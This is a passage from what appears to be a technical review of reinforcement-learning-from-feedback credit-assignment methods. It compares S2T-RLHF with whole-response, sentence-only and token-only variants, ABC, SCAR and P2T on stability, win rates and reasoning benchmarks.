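| Sentence-only | 0.00372 | 0.00619 | 0.00132 | 0.00870 |
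| Token-only | 0.00455 | 0.00902 | 0.00622 | 0.00952 |
| Combined | 0.00418 | 0.00837 | 0.00101 | 0.00719 |

The best evidence for S2T-RLHF is that the early change in objective is about a tenth as large as with a whole-response reward. The paper describes this as a tenfold reduction across both periods, but the late reduction is only 35%. The reported spread is larger than the average for every version in both periods. For example, the early figures are 0.011 ± 0.034 for the whole-response version and 0.001 ± 0.013 for the combined version.

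The evidence on KL divergence is inconsistent. In the main figure, which shows representative runs, the combined version moves furthest from the reference policy, followed by token-only, sentence-only and whole-response. According to the text, however, the combined version drifts less than the token-only version. The three-seed averages late in training match the text, at 0.00837 ± 0.00289 for the combined version and 0.00902 ± 0.00264 for token-only, but the difference is only about a quarter of either spread. It is therefore unclear which of the two drifts more, though both moved further than the whole-response version.

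Greater KL divergence doesn't necessarily mean training was unstable. The final average rewards followed the same order as the KL divergences in the main figure, with the combined version highest and the whole-response version lowest. Entropy stayed in a similar range for all four. But the variance of the reward model's scores, which the researchers also list as a sign of instability, was lowest for the whole-response version in both periods. Late in training, it was 0.24, compared with 0.45 for the combined version.

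Another experiment in the appendix weakens the case against token-level credit. The token-only version gives every sentence the same share, so before any limits apply, the average token in a 5-token sentence gets four times as much credit as one in a 20-token sentence. Making the shares proportional to sentence length removed this imbalance and reduced the early change in objective from 0.00622 to 0.00229, which closed three-quarters of the gap between the token-only and combined versions. Much of the token-only version's volatility may therefore come from how it treats short sentences.

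The researchers also had two automated judges compare the combined version's answers with those of the others. Each cell gives the percentages of comparisons that the combined version won and lost, and the rest were ties.

| Compared with | GPT-4o mini | 7B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-response | 53.0 / 36.5 | 51.1 / 39.5 |
| Sentence-only | 54.5 / 35.4 | 49.5 / 44.6 |
| Token-only | 48.6 / 41.6 | 52.2 / 43.5 |
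| ABC | 51.5 / 38.0 | 48.7 / 43.8 |
| SCAR | 48.1 / 43.1 | 45.8 / 44.1 |

These comparisons favour the combined version, but they don't show that sentences are a better unit than tokens. In separate ablations, the sentence-only version won 48.5% of its comparisons with the whole-response version and lost 39.1%, while the token-only version won 51.4% and lost 38.8%. On prompts from other datasets, the combined version lost slightly more often than it won against ABC on two toxicity tests and against SCAR on a test of harmful requests.

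No people judged the answers, and the 7-billion-parameter judge belongs to the same model family as the reward model used in training, so the two may share biases. The researchers repeated the win-rate comparison with Qwen3 4B, where S2T-RLHF won 56.8% of comparisons with the whole-response version and lost 29.8%. They measured stability only on Gemma. Each training step took 82% longer with S2T-RLHF, mostly because of the extra reward-model evaluations.

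### Stress tests at high learning rates

The main experiments used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶. Chen and colleagues also examined the first 500 steps at 5 × 10⁻⁶, 8 × 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, where noisy updates have larger effects. At all three rates, the token-only version moved away from the reference policy fastest and its entropy fluctuated most, although it often reached a higher objective. The combined version, S2T-RLHF, was smoother and drifted less than the token-only version, but at the highest rate it generally drifted further than the whole-response and sentence-only versions.

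A fourth test set the KL constraint to 0.1, and token-only training still fluctuated more than the combined version. The researchers call this constraint stricter, but their main experiments used a KL coefficient of 0.15. If 0.1 refers to the same coefficient, the penalty was weaker. The only evidence from the four tests is training curves, without the three-seed averages available for the main experiments.

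ABC and SCAR did much worse in a run at 10⁻⁵. Their training rewards fell below zero and stayed there for much of the run, and ABC's KL divergence began to spike after about 450 steps. S2T-RLHF's reward did not fall below zero. Chen and colleagues attribute the collapse to assigning credit too finely, but the evidence is a single run per method. S2T-RLHF also limits how much credit can vary between tokens, while ABC as originally published does not. Running ABC with the same limit would show whether the collapse came from assigning credit too finely or from a few extreme weights.

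### Tasks with checkable answers

Token-level credit has performed more consistently on reasoning tasks. P2T, the method in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, starts from a process reward model, which scores each reasoning step. It uses gradients to estimate how much the step's score would change if a neutral padding token replaced each token. The token's reward is then

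step score × (1 + η × the token's share of the total influence within the step)

with η usually set to 0.5. P2T adds this reward to GRPO's advantage for the final answer. It beat GRPO in all 40 combinations of model and benchmark, with average gains of 2.5 to 9.4 points. In one comparison, it reached GRPO's best accuracy in a third to a quarter as many training steps.

P2T uses more information than GRPO, which uses only whether the final answer is correct. In an ablation with Qwen2.5-Math 7B, accuracy was 48.0% with final answers alone, 50.6% with step scores added, and 53.8% when P2T divided those scores among tokens. More than half of the improvement came from dividing scores within steps.

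It is unclear why this division helps so much. In a 100-token step, the average token has 1% of the influence, so the formula raises its reward by only 0.5%. Even a token with 20% of the influence gets just 10% more. P2T also does not account for whether a token raised or lowered the step's score, so a correct word in a wrong step can receive the largest penalty. A version that did account for this reached only 52.6%. The choice of process reward model mattered more: accuracy ranged from 50.0% to 53.8% across three models.

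Token-level credit may still work better for reasoning tasks than for human preferences. A wrong sign in a calculation can make the answer wrong, and a model trained to judge steps can narrow down where the mistake occurred. A preference for one chatbot answer may depend on its tone, length and completeness together, so there may be no small group of decisive tokens. Different people may also weigh these qualities differently. Chen and colleagues themselves expect sentence-level shares to be less suitable for proofs and code, where correctness depends on closely connected steps.

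Program checks can make the relevant tokens easier to identify. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains models on several checks at once, such as whether a database query has the right format, runs without an error and returns the right result. In one example, the query reads from a table called "telefone", which does not exist. The method compares the model's next-token predictions with and without the error message and places most of the penalty where the predictions change, mainly on the wrong table name. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 73.2% accuracy on six database tests, compared with 71.6% when each check's credit was spread evenly.

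DATC's results show that finer credit can also help with following general instructions, where answers are hard to check. P2T did not help when Hu and colleagues tried it on the same task with a reward model that scored only complete responses. P2T won 36.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, compared with 37.4% for GRPO. P2T's success on reasoning tasks may therefore depend on a model that can score individual steps.
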